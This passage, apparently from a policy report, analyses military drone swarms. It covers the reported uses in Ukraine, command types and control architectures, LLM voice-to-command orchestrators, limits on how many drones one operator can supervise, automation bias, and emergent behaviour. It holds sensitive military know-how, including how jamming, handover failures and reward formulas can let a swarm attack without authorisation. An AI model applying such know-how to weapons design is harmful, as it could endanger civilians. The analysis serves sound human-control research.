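| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | The Straits Times |
| "Atlas" (China) | Nearly 100 drones fly in formation under the control of one vehicle | Unclear | Social media post |

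Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, is probably the best-documented example. A member of Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones that operators fly one at a time. As a user, he isn't an independent evaluator, but he has less to gain from exaggerating than the manufacturer does.

Swarmer's claims need more caution. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that Ukraine had used the company's technology in combat since April 2024, whereas The Straits Times dates the technology's first reported success to September 2025. Both may be correct if early uses failed or went unreported. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, far more than the three in its reported success. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, also state that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and urge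 NATO to follow quickly. Fink shares the name of Swarmer's chief executive, so the article is hardly independent confirmation.

The head of The Fourth Law, a competing Ukrainian company that makes drones more autonomous, told AFP that swarms were "completely overrated" because they make a good science fiction story. He has his own products to promote, but a single drone that can complete an attack without its pilot may indeed matter more in this war than coordination between drones.

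The cargo flights may not count as a swarm. The drones take off one after another and, according to the ministry, a central system calculates their routes, which is more like the light show than Perdix. The ministry calls the technology "multi-drone control". One operator is in charge of a group and can switch between drones with a click, so the flights still raise the question of how many drones a person can handle, even if the drones hardly interact.

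Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Straits Times describes Israel's use of drones to track down rocket crews in Gaza in 2021 as the first combat drone swarm, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated. *Así operan los poderosos enjambres de drones autónomos* (2026), by the Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca, reproduces a social media post about China's Atlas system. The post describes a launch and a formation, but neither is evidence that the drones have been used in combat or can divide targets among themselves. For the United States, there is stronger public evidence of experiments, such as Perdix and a DARPA programme that aimed for swarms of about 250 robots, than of swarms in service.

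The boldest claim comes from a Russian news item, Life.ru's *Перегрузка ПВО на 400%* ("Overloading air defences by 400%"), which says that groups of 20 to 30 drones divided the roles of scout, decoy and attacker among themselves in February 2026. It also says that Russian swarms have moved from trials to operational use. No independent source supports this. Planners can also assign such roles before launch, and the attack would look much the same from the ground.

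In all three Ukrainian systems, a person still chooses the area or the target. With Pasika, the operator identifies each target and orders the strike, but with Swarmer, the bombers engage automatically once the operator has picked a target through the scout. Neither system's drones select targets themselves, so both swarms seem to fall outside the GGE's characterisation of LAWS.

Fink told AFP that the technology is not yet good enough to judge whether a target is relevant, and that people should remain in control. His company's swarms are therefore limited partly by technology and partly by choice. Better target recognition would remove the technical limit, and an army short of operators would then have a strong incentive to reconsider the choice.

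## How people direct a swarm: commands, control architectures and coordination

When an operator tells twenty drones to search a valley for military vehicles, the order has to reach every drone, and the drones have to divide up the valley among themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli therefore distinguish three layers. *Command* covers the orders people give. The *control architecture* determines how an order spreads through the swarm. *Intra-swarm coordination* is how the robots divide tasks among themselves. An operator takes part directly only in command and otherwise depends mostly on choices engineers made before the mission.

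Suppose some of the twenty drones carry warheads, and the swarm may search only inside the valley and for no more than an hour. A drone that finds what looks like a military vehicle sends the operator a picture and a position, and the operator has to authorise any attack. The swarm then selects the drone that will carry it out. As long as this arrangement works, a person selects each target, so the swarm probably isn't a LAWS. But it needs radio links between the operator and the swarm, and usually among the drones. An enemy can jam these links, and hills can block them.

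### Five kinds of command

A *low-level command* is the most detailed kind of order and spells out the steps. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of telling a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Robots could already follow such orders in tests and simulations in 2020, but programmers first had to define "red thing" and "protective boundary". In the valley, somebody likewise has to define "military vehicle" by features the drones' cameras can detect. The operator decides where and when the drones apply this definition, but probably didn't write it and may not know that it also matches a farmer's army-surplus lorry.

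An operator can instead state a *higher-level intent* and leave the steps to the robots. At a fire, the order might be to secure a perimeter and create a path for rescue vehicles, and the robots would work out together what that means in the situation. The swarm then determines what counts as achieving the operator's purpose, and if it gets this wrong, the operator may notice only from the result. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill".

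Soldiers can often act on very little guidance. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) recalls the paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy in 1944 and proved very hard to fight. He suggests that an instruction as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can be enough for such groups. Soldiers would understand without being told that this did not apply to French farmers, but a robot would need that exception in its software.

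With *behaviour selection*, each robot stores a library of behaviours, such as "search", "track" and "return", and the operator picks one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the operator to a switch. An army can load the choice before the mission or change it during it, but changing it works only if the operator knows what each behaviour looks like in practice and can reach the swarm in time. The method fails when the library contains no behaviour that suits the situation.

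The operator can also *approve plans* that the machines propose. In DARPA's CODE project, the supervisor can approve a plan or ask for more data. In the valley, the swarm might propose sending three drones to a farmyard for a closer look. The operator can check this plan before the drones act, but never sees a good alternative that the software did not generate. Similarly, a commander is unlikely to consider a fuel depot that staff left off the target list.

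Finally, people can set *limits of space and time*, such as the "box" of airspace set aside for the Perdix drones. Pilots already knew the idea from missions in which a fighter crew searches an assigned area for targets that another aircraft then attacks. A limit restricts where and when the swarm operates, but not what it does there. It can also fail without anyone noticing, because if an enemy falsifies the satellite signals that the drones use for navigation, a drone may leave its assigned area while its software still registers a position inside it.

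UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a short brief based on the same research, treats limits as part of every operation, so they accompany the other commands. The order in the valley, for example, combines a box and a time limit with a low-level command to search and a requirement to ask before attacking.

Several people may also share the operator's job. Scharre suggests that one person could monitor the state of the vehicles while another sets goals and a third approves risky actions such as the use of force. This would give the person who approves attacks more time for each one. But that person might not know what a colleague has just noticed. For example, they might look at a clear picture of a lorry without knowing that the drone's position readings have been unreliable for ten minutes.

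### Four ways to distribute an order

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four control architectures. How each would handle the search of the valley is inferred from their descriptions, not from a trial. The inference also assumes a lock that prevents a drone from attacking a vehicle until it has received authorisation to attack that particular vehicle. None of the architectures includes such a lock automatically, so engineers would have to add it.

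Under *centralised control*, one robot receives the operator's command and gives the others their tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where all coordination goes through the control centre but pilots fly their own aircraft. In the valley, the controller drone would assign every other drone a strip of ground and collect what they find. The operator could get a fairly complete picture from that one drone and recall the whole swarm by sending it a single message.

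The controller is also what an enemy would most like to destroy. Engineers can arrange for the drone with the lowest tail number or the highest position to take over, provided it has the necessary capabilities. But a handover can lose orders. Suppose the operator authorises an attack on a lorry, sees civilians gathering around it and cancels. If the controller crashes before it passes on the cancellation, its successor may have a record of only the authorisation.

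If the operator loses contact with the controller, they lose sight of the entire swarm at once. The controller can continue the search, and the lock prevents attacks on anything new. But the operator can no longer stop an attack that is already authorised.

*Hierarchical control* divides the swarm into squads. The operator sends commands to several leader drones, which instruct the drones in their squads. Larger swarms may have more levels. With four squads of five, losing contact with one leader hides a quarter of the valley from the operator. A recall might then reach three squads while the fourth continues under the old order. Each level also adds delay. Experts told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that this architecture works best in small groups.

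Under *ensemble-level control*, the operator broadcasts one command to the whole swarm and each robot determines how to carry it out. No single drone is essential. The operator knows the goal and the limits, but not which drone will search which slope. When the operator authorises an attack, the drones select which of them will carry it out. If two armed drones cannot receive each other's messages, each may calculate that it is best placed and attack, hitting the lorry with twice the explosive the operator expected.

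A recall can reach every drone in range at once, so ensemble-level control is good for stopping a swarm quickly. But a drone behind a ridge may miss the message, and there is no squad leader to notice that it is missing. Engineers could require each drone to acknowledge a recall, so that the operator at least knows which ones have not. If the operator loses contact completely, the search continues much as before because it never depended on regular instructions. This would help an army whose signals are being jammed, but it also means that losing contact prevents only new attacks, while the search and any attacks already under way continue.

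*Behavioural control* uses the libraries described above. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the stored behaviours to standard operating procedures, soldiers' written instructions for routine situations. The operator orders "search", and the drones divide the valley and exchange information. Once a drone finds a vehicle, it may switch to tracking "or even targeting" without a new command. The lock therefore has to come between tracking and attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recognise that a targeting mission may require contact with a human operator for legal, political or operational reasons.

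With behavioural control, the library of stored behaviours includes the response to a lost link. The drones may fly home, circle or finish the search, and the operator can know in advance which they will do. This is an advantage, but it depends on what the designers stored. They could also store a rule that lets the drones attack without authorisation once contact is lost. The swarm would then become a LAWS when it lost contact, and nobody could recall it.

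Under every architecture, the lock blocks new attacks when the link fails, but the operator also can't cancel an earlier authorisation. Authorisations that expire after a minute or two would reduce this danger, but they would also let an enemy protect its vehicles by jamming the radio. An army that expects heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to let authorisations last longer or cover more than one vehicle. If it extends them far enough, the operator will be approving a search for targets rather than an attack.

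### Four ways for the robots to divide the work

After the robots receive an order, they still have to coordinate. In the *leader-follower* method, one robot leads and the others follow its path or carry out tasks that it assigns. People choose the goals and the places of interest, and the leader works out the routes. The leader's mistakes can quickly spread to the whole group. If it misreads its position and heads into the wrong valley, followers that only maintain a set distance from it will go there too.

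*Consensus algorithms* let the robots exchange messages until they agree, usually through votes or auctions. In an auction for the lorry, each armed drone might bid according to its distance, remaining battery power and warhead. The operator has decided to attack the lorry, but which drone attacks depends on how engineers designed the bidding. If the bids ignore warhead size, the winning drone may cause more damage than the operator intended. Auctions also need working communication links, because if jamming splits the swarm in two, each half can hold its own auction and choose its own winner.

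Letting the robots vote on routes is harmless, but their vote on whether a vehicle is military may be worth little. Twenty drones with the same recognition software are likely to make the same mistake about the same army-surplus lorry, and an operator who reads "18 of 20 agree" could easily take it for 18 independent assessments.

A *utility function* is a formula that scores every possible result, and the swarm chooses the actions with the highest expected score. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a NATO publication in which a swarm watches for fast attack boats and relates each action to the common goal of minimising damage to a ship. In the valley, finding a vehicle might add ten points and losing a drone might subtract four. If flying low past a guarded bridge has a 50 per cent chance of finding a vehicle and a 50 per cent chance of losing the drone, the expected score is 5 − 2 = 3, so the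 swarm sends the drone.

People control such a swarm through the scores, and this control fails when they leave something out. If the formula contains no penalty for frightening villagers, the drones will fly at rooftop height whenever that helps the search. Rules that must never be broken, such as the duty to ask before attacking, should be hard limits outside the formula, because a reward can outweigh a penalty. If an unauthorised attack loses 100 points but destroying a missile launcher gains 150, the swarm scores higher by attacking without permission than by not attacking.

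In *emergent coordination*, each robot reacts to what its neighbours do, without explicit messages between them. A drone that detects another to its left might turn right, for example, and the swarm spreads across the valley without any plan. Scharre points out that such swarms are immune to direct jamming of their communications. But people set only the local rules and the outer limits, and the group's behaviour is very hard to predict. If a cancellation reaches only one drone, that drone cannot pass it on to the others.

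Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that each of these methods could in theory work with any architecture. But some combinations are awkward. Under centralised control the robots do not cooperate directly, so every bid in an auction would have to pass through the controller. More often, one swarm will mix methods, for example by reaching consensus on shared data while following a leader's route.

Scharre's earlier list put architectures and coordination on a single scale, from centralised and hierarchical control to consensus and then emergent coordination. Separating them is more useful for anyone writing rules, because a swarm's degree of decentralisation is a poor guide to who selects its targets. For example, a central controller may pick the targets itself, and drones that vote on their routes may attack only what a person has chosen.

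### Why no architecture is best at everything

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank the architectures on five attributes they developed for their study. The table describes their rankings in words. They do not discuss the predictability of hierarchical control separately, but they generally regard simpler architectures as more predictable, which would place hierarchical control between centralised and ensemble-level control.

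| Attribute | Centralised | Hierarchical | Ensemble-level | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience: the swarm continues despite losses or jamming | Low, better with a succession | Medium | High | High |
| Predictability: the operator can tell in advance how the swarm will carry out an order | High | Probably medium | Low | High for situations in the library |
| Influence: the operator can step in and change what the swarm does | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
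| Speed: the swarm acts soon after an order | Slower | Slower, especially in large groups | Faster | Faster |
| Sophistication: the technology is advanced and may handle complex tasks | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |

These rankings are "relative and not absolute", and are not based on measurements. "High" resilience means that an ensemble-level swarm should cope better than a centralised one of the same size in the same conditions, not that it would survive any particular amount of jamming. In practice the conditions would rarely be the same, since an army would probably choose ensemble-level control for large swarms and poor links, and hierarchical control for small groups.

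The attributes conflict because the same feature often helps one and harms another. Centralised control is predictable partly because all instructions pass through one robot, but this also makes it fragile. Letting every drone reassign tasks makes the swarm resilient, but the operator cannot know beforehand which drone will do what. More advanced software may handle harder tasks, but it is also harder for people to understand.

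Behavioural control comes closest to avoiding these conflicts. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate it as resilient, fast, sophisticated and predictable, and weak only on influence. These ratings overstate its merits, because none of the five attributes covers how well a swarm copes with situations its designers did not foresee. Elsewhere, they describe difficulty with such situations as the main weakness of behavioural control and a reason to prefer ensemble-level control where uncertainty is high.

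Their reasoning about influence is less convincing. They define influence as the operator's ability to intervene, but infer that sophisticated swarms allow less of it because they need less human input. A swarm that needs fewer instructions can still follow the ones it receives. An ensemble-level swarm may even respond to a recall sooner than a centralised one, because the message goes straight to every drone. Its operator does lose detailed influence, such as the ability to move one drone away from a village and leave the others where they are.

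The ranking on speed also depends on how speed is measured. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mean the time between an order and the start of the action, which favours a broadcast. Scharre looks at how long a swarm takes to find a good solution. Central planning may be faster on that measure, because a decentralised swarm can need several rounds to settle on a solution. In the valley, a broadcast would get all twenty drones moving at once, while a controller would start them later but might divide the ground better. Scharre also notes that decentralised swarms react faster to local events, because a drone that meets unexpected fire does not have to wait for instructions.

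Which attributes matter most depends on the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may come first in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, whereas predictability may matter more against "soft" (lightly protected) targets. They also list factors outside the architecture, such as the terrain, the quality of the links, the operator's training and how much people know about the area before launch. Centralised control has many advantages in a valley with farms and a working radio link, but it would be a poor choice if the enemy could jam the controller within minutes.

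Scharre thinks the best swarm would use central planning while its communication links are good and switch to decentralised decisions when they are not. This is sensible engineering, but the swarm would become less predictable when the link deteriorates, which is also when the operator receives the least information about it. Whoever authorises the mission would therefore have to judge it under the weakest form of control the swarm might adopt.

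### Commanding a swarm in plain language

Andrew Ilachinski, an analyst at CNA quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, says the language used to command a swarm has to be precise enough to produce unambiguous behaviour, yet simple enough for an operator who cannot program. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and code from ordinary sentences, seem to offer a way to meet both requirements.

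In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for groups of vehicles. Defense One (2026) described the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying drones in bulk, after its earlier Replicator programme missed a key target for acquiring thousands of them. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said commanders should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. Such commands are close to the higher-level intent that seemed out of reach in 2020.

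The companies involved have set different limits on their participation. OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google withdrew in February, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), based on records Bloomberg saw, reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

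Software that translates an operator's words into commands has no authority to choose targets, but its errors can still change who gets attacked. If an operator says "not the lorry by the school, the one by the bridge" and the software misinterprets the sentence, the swarm receives a properly authorised order to attack the wrong lorry.

There is little public evidence on how well the military systems work. The Pentagon plans to publish results from its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest only when the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The contest was to last six months and run through five phases, from software development to real-world tests, according to The Decoder. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that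 the programme had advanced and described its purpose as letting one operator direct a mixed fleet.

Civilian research shows the mechanism more clearly. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a paper by two researchers at the company SlimX.ai, describes a system they built to turn speech or text into a "behaviour tree", a branching plan that specifies which action the robots take under which conditions. The command first passes through a translator and a safety filter. An LLM then writes the tree, and a conventional program checks its format and compares every action with a list of permitted ones. If anything is missing or not on the list, the robots do not receive the plan, so the LLM cannot authorise its own plans.

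Majeed and Majid tested their LLM on 50 commands that it had not seen in training. Before they trained it for the task, it produced no acceptable plans unless the prompt included examples. Afterwards, 72 per cent of its plans passed the check without examples and 98 per cent passed with two. Those are good results for a fairly small model, but the check covers only a plan's format and whether its actions are permitted, so a plan to search the wrong valley could still pass. The tests took place in a simulator, with tasks such as finding a target and changing colour to red. The researchers did not test the safety filter separately, and they acknowledge that the system does not yet prove that the robots will behave safely while carrying out a plan.

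Their list of permitted actions closely resembles the library in behavioural control, with an LLM selecting and arranging the actions. It therefore keeps some of that architecture's predictability. *Auto-HSI* (2026) instead has LLMs respond to free-form requests by writing the code that runs on each robot. An operator can ask for behaviour that no engineer stored in advance, which addresses the main weakness of a fixed library. But the new code has not been tested, as a stored behaviour could have been. The researchers leave swarms that coordinate entirely by self-organisation to future work.

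Other systems adjust the order itself. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) uses LLMs to detect what a user intends and to adapt the command to the robots' current state. If eight of the twenty drones were low on power, such a system might shrink the search or slow it down. This could save the operator a lot of work, but the swarm would then carry out a somewhat different order from the one the operator gave, so the operator needs to see the revised order before the drones act on it.

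Spoken commands seem better suited to starting a search than to stopping an attack. In Majeed and Majid's tests, the speech translator they preferred took about four seconds per command on average, before the LLM had written anything. That delay hardly matters in an hour-long search, but it matters a great deal if the operator has just seen civilians beside the target. A recall should therefore have its own button that bypasses the language software. The rule that no drone may attack without authorisation should also be enforced outside that software, since an LLM summarising a long order could leave out the words "ask me first".

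Plain language does not solve the problem of a lost link either. Donovan wants the human, as "the ethical decision maker", always to understand what the system is doing and why. Yet according to Breaking Defense, the contest's guidelines warn that jamming or natural obstacles may sometimes prevent the software from reaching a human. The outlet adds that the orchestrator should adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. Nobody can follow what a swarm is doing while it is out of contact, so Donovan's requirement cannot always be met. In the valley, the drones could safely revise their search routes during such a gap, provided the software cannot add a vehicle to the list of targets the operator has approved.

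## How far one person can supervise and predict a swarm

An operator who must authorise a swarm's attacks needs enough time and understanding to judge each request, and must be able to predict roughly what the swarm will do between requests. Either condition can fail without the other. An operator may have plenty of time to supervise one slow drone and still be surprised by it, or may be able to predict where a hundred drones on fixed routes will go but be unable to examine what each one finds. When jamming cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer supervise the swarm and can rely only on prediction.

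### How many drones one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with the robot before leaving it alone again, and it includes thinking as well as pressing buttons. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

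fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is dealing with while the others work unattended.

Suppose each drone over the valley needs a 20-second check every 300 seconds and works unattended for the other 280. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is then 280/20 + 1 = 15, which leaves the operator no spare time. With 60 drones, the operator can either check each one for five seconds or give 15 the full 20 seconds and ignore the other 45.

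Even the limit of 15 holds only if the drones need attention one at a time. If three need it at once, the third waits 40 seconds. Later versions of the model therefore add waiting time and the time people take to switch between robots. If the operator needs ten seconds to remember what a drone was doing before each 20-second check, the limit drops to 280/30 + 1, or about ten.

People also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work by itself from the time a person thinks it can. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each drone and returns to it after 100 seconds, although it could have managed 280, can serve only 100/20 + 1 = 6 drones. In a study testing the paper's model, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. The robots' abilities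 set an upper limit on that number, and the worse people's estimates were, the further they fell below it.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation to reach the opposite conclusion, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as fan-out. The result depends on how much the times vary and the order in which the person serves the robots. The two findings may not conflict, because a simulated operator who follows a good schedule doesn't misjudge the robots. The lower estimate is safer to use for weapons.

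The formula also leaves out several things that matter for control. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has more to remember. They add that engineers can increase neglect time just by making a robot slower, and that extra robots are useless if there is too little work or they get in each other's way.

A bigger problem for weapons is that neglect time depends on how well the robot performs, not on how long a human assessment remains valid. A drone may search efficiently for 280 seconds even though a bus stopped beside its target after 30. The formula also uses an average interaction time, but some decisions take much longer than others. If the operator of 15 drones spends two minutes deciding whether to authorise an attack on a lorry, six other checks fall due during that time.

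Fan-out describes robots that a person serves one at a time, and a swarm partly avoids this limit because one order can go to the whole group. More frequent orders don't necessarily improve control, since an order that arrives before the swarm has settled can split it into disconnected groups. Even with a swarm, a person can't judge targets as a group, so ten suspicious lorries require ten judgements, whether five drones found them or a hundred. The number of attack decisions is therefore a better measure of an operator's burden than the number of drones.

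### A hundred robots in a mock town

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that aimed for swarms of about 250 robots. In October 2019, an anonymous expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that people were a long way from interacting intuitively with swarms of that size. Two years later, at the programme's final exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a single "swarm commander" deployed about a hundred drones and ground vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

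The commander worked in a room without a view of the site and saw the robots on a three-dimensional map in a virtual-reality headset. Most orders, such as one to survey a building, went to groups, and software selected suitable robots. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds, and the researchers counted estimates of 60 or more as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, reached that level.

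Some periods were harder than the average suggests. On the day official visitors watched, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 16 per cent of the estimates in that time showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the team was dealing with a failing communications network. An operator in combat would probably also be busiest when something has gone wrong, which is when good judgement matters most.

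There are other reasons not to take the "Yes!" too far:

- Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years.
- The hundred robots were not all physical. The commander's count on the visitors' day reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated vehicles.
- The headset could not track eye movements, so the researchers took visual workload from an existing model of a person supervising one aircraft. One of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload.
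- The commander had help. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders.

OFFSET included simulated attacks, but nobody had to decide whether to use real force. Printed tags stood for enemy fighters, civilians and explosives. A robot's camera read the tag, a table gave its meaning, and the robot could "neutralise" an enemy over Bluetooth. The commander could send robots against a hostile tag but never had to work out whether an unclear figure was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might increase the workload. Live video was little help for checking, because earlier exercises had shown that the images were poor and the network had little capacity for them.

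The commanders' comments are more informative about judgement than the averages. In one early shift, the software could assign an order to both real and simulated drones, so one commander had to pick out only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. This was the closest the exercise came to a decision about real danger to people. It required attention to individual drones, and the commander reported feeling "red lined" at the time. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders while position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind".

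The trials are good evidence that one trained person can send a hundred robots on a mission by commanding them in groups. They provide little evidence about whether that person could examine the attacks such a swarm might propose.

### What operators notice in smaller swarms

Two 2026 studies measured more directly how well people understand what they are watching. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset showing a miniature model of the city. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute.

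| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload reported by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198, 382 and 482 points for the whole fleet. The fleet's output was therefore still growing at 15 drones, although awareness of the individual drones had already fallen sharply at ten. One way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, and by that test these pilots had not yet reached their limit. An army that chose the size of its swarms by output alone could easily give operators more drones than they can keep track of.

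The pilots mostly lost track of the drones rather than the mission. One explained that with fewer drones he could work on strategy, but with many his priority was to keep everyone safe. Another thought that in real life "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". There were only six pilots, and they differed widely, so the exact figures could easily change in a bigger study. The task also involved no decision on force, and it dealt with buildings, which do not move or hide.

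In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how sudden changes in a swarm's size affect its operator. They showed 34 people recruited online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changes of two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. After changes of eight or more, viewers were less accurate if the swarm had grown and more accurate if it had shrunk, compared with when its size had stayed the same.

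Viewers also tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had not changed, as if the effort of following the larger swarm lingered. In a real operation, the number of drones on the operator's screen may change abruptly, for example when eight drones come out from behind a ridge and regain contact. If one of them immediately sends a request for permission to attack, the operator may have to decide while still adjusting to the change.

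This experiment tested only monitoring, not decisions on force, and its participants were not trained operators. Hunt and colleagues note that software could detect most missing drones, which would leave people to assign tasks and handle new problems. They also cite earlier research that makes a universal limit on swarm size look impractical, because the number of robots a person can manage varies too much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

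### Automation bias and the requests that never come

*Situational awareness* means knowing what is happening, understanding it and being able to anticipate what comes next. An operator who loses it depends more on the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to assume that all is well because the machine has raised no alarm, despite signs to the contrary. Loss of situational awareness and automation bias reinforce each other, because an operator who has lost track of events has little to check a suggestion against.

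The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study relied on the automation more as the fleet grew. One took manual control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. Another said of flying 15 drones that it was easier to "just let it go". This reliance was not necessarily bias, since it is sensible to trust an autopilot that flies well. None of these three experiments measured automation bias, which would have required making the machine give wrong advice and counting how often people noticed.

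In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft also failed to identify itself electronically, so automation bias was not the only cause. The Patriot crew's formal power to refuse did not prevent the mistake, even though they were supervising one weapon system rather than a swarm.

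A large swarm can make such mistakes harder to catch. Suppose an operator receives 12 requests to attack every minute and 98 per cent of them are correct. On average, a wrong one arrives about every four minutes, after 49 correct ones. An operator who approves everything will be right 98 per cent of the time, so checking will come to seem unnecessary. Yet over an hour the operator would approve about 14 attacks on the wrong targets.

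One of the pilots in the headset study suggested that drones report only unusual problems, which would save time. This works for problems a drone can detect, such as low batteries and lost satellite signals, but not for errors it makes with high confidence. If a drone confidently classifies a farmer's lorry as a military one, it won't report a problem.

### The dispute over emergent behaviour

An operator might be able to supervise a swarm less closely if its behaviour were predictable. But robots in a swarm react to one another, which can produce *emergent behaviour* that engineers have not programmed into any individual robot. For this reason, the experts who doubt that people can control swarms appropriately consider them inherently unpredictable. Others think that people can predict and limit a swarm's broad behaviour without knowing what each robot will do.

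The argument that swarms are inherently unpredictable starts with the number of possible interactions between drones. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A gust of wind that delays one drone by a second may change which drone takes the next task, and therefore where its neighbours go. An engineer who knows every line of the software may still be unable to predict where a particular drone will be in ten minutes.

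An operator may still be able to predict well what the group will do when individual robots are unpredictable. Suppose the valley consists of 100 equal squares, and each of 20 drones searches one randomly chosen square per minute. After ten minutes the drones have made 200 searches. The chance that all of them missed a given square is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent, so the operator can expect the swarm to have covered about 87 squares. After half an hour, it will probably have covered all of them. The operator can use these estimates to plan the search without knowing which drone will search which square.

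The calculation works because the drones choose independently. If they attract one another, they might all crowd into the same corner, and the estimate would be wrong. The more the robots' choices depend on each other, the less useful an average is to the operator. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list other factors that affect whether people can control a swarm's collective behaviour, including its size, its design, the flow of information within it and what each robot can do alone. People choose most of these, so calling every swarm inherently unpredictable is an overstatement.

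But the defenders of swarms also need to specify what they can predict:

- *The individual robot:* which drone goes where, and which one attacks.
- *The group's pattern:* how much ground the swarm covers, how fast, and whether it stays together.
- *The effects on people:* who is near a target when a drone attacks it, and what happens to them.

An operator may predict the pattern very well and still be unable to predict the effects. Even if they know that the swarm will have searched 87 squares, they don't know whether a family will be standing beside the lorry in one of them, because that depends on the family and not on the swarm's programming. A single drone involves the same uncertainty. A swarm can increase it by finding more targets in more places at the same time, or reduce it if one drone keeps watching the lorry while another approaches.

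Predicting the swarm's pattern may be enough for an engineer who has to fill gaps in a search, but not for a commander who has to judge proportionality, because that legal judgment depends on the effects on people. The commander needs to predict which drone will attack only if it changes those effects, for example because the drones carry different warheads.

Engineers can also limit a swarm's actions without being able to predict them. If only six of the twenty drones are armed, with one warhead each, the swarm can carry out at most six attacks. A boundary and a time limit restrict these attacks to the valley and the next hour, as long as the navigation works. These limits hold however the drones interact, so they are a good answer to the worry about emergent behaviour. They are much less useful for distinguishing lawful attacks from unlawful ones, because six attacks on farmers could also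 fall within them.

### What testing and verification can establish

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system always has a certain property. This is difficult for swarms because the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the number of drones, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. If each drone can be in only ten states, twenty drones have 10 to the power of 20 possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 3,000 years. Kegeleirs and Birattari explain that this problem severely limited early methods. Newer methods can handle larger swarms, for example by estimating probabilities, but some need a great deal of expert knowledge and others verify only the software.

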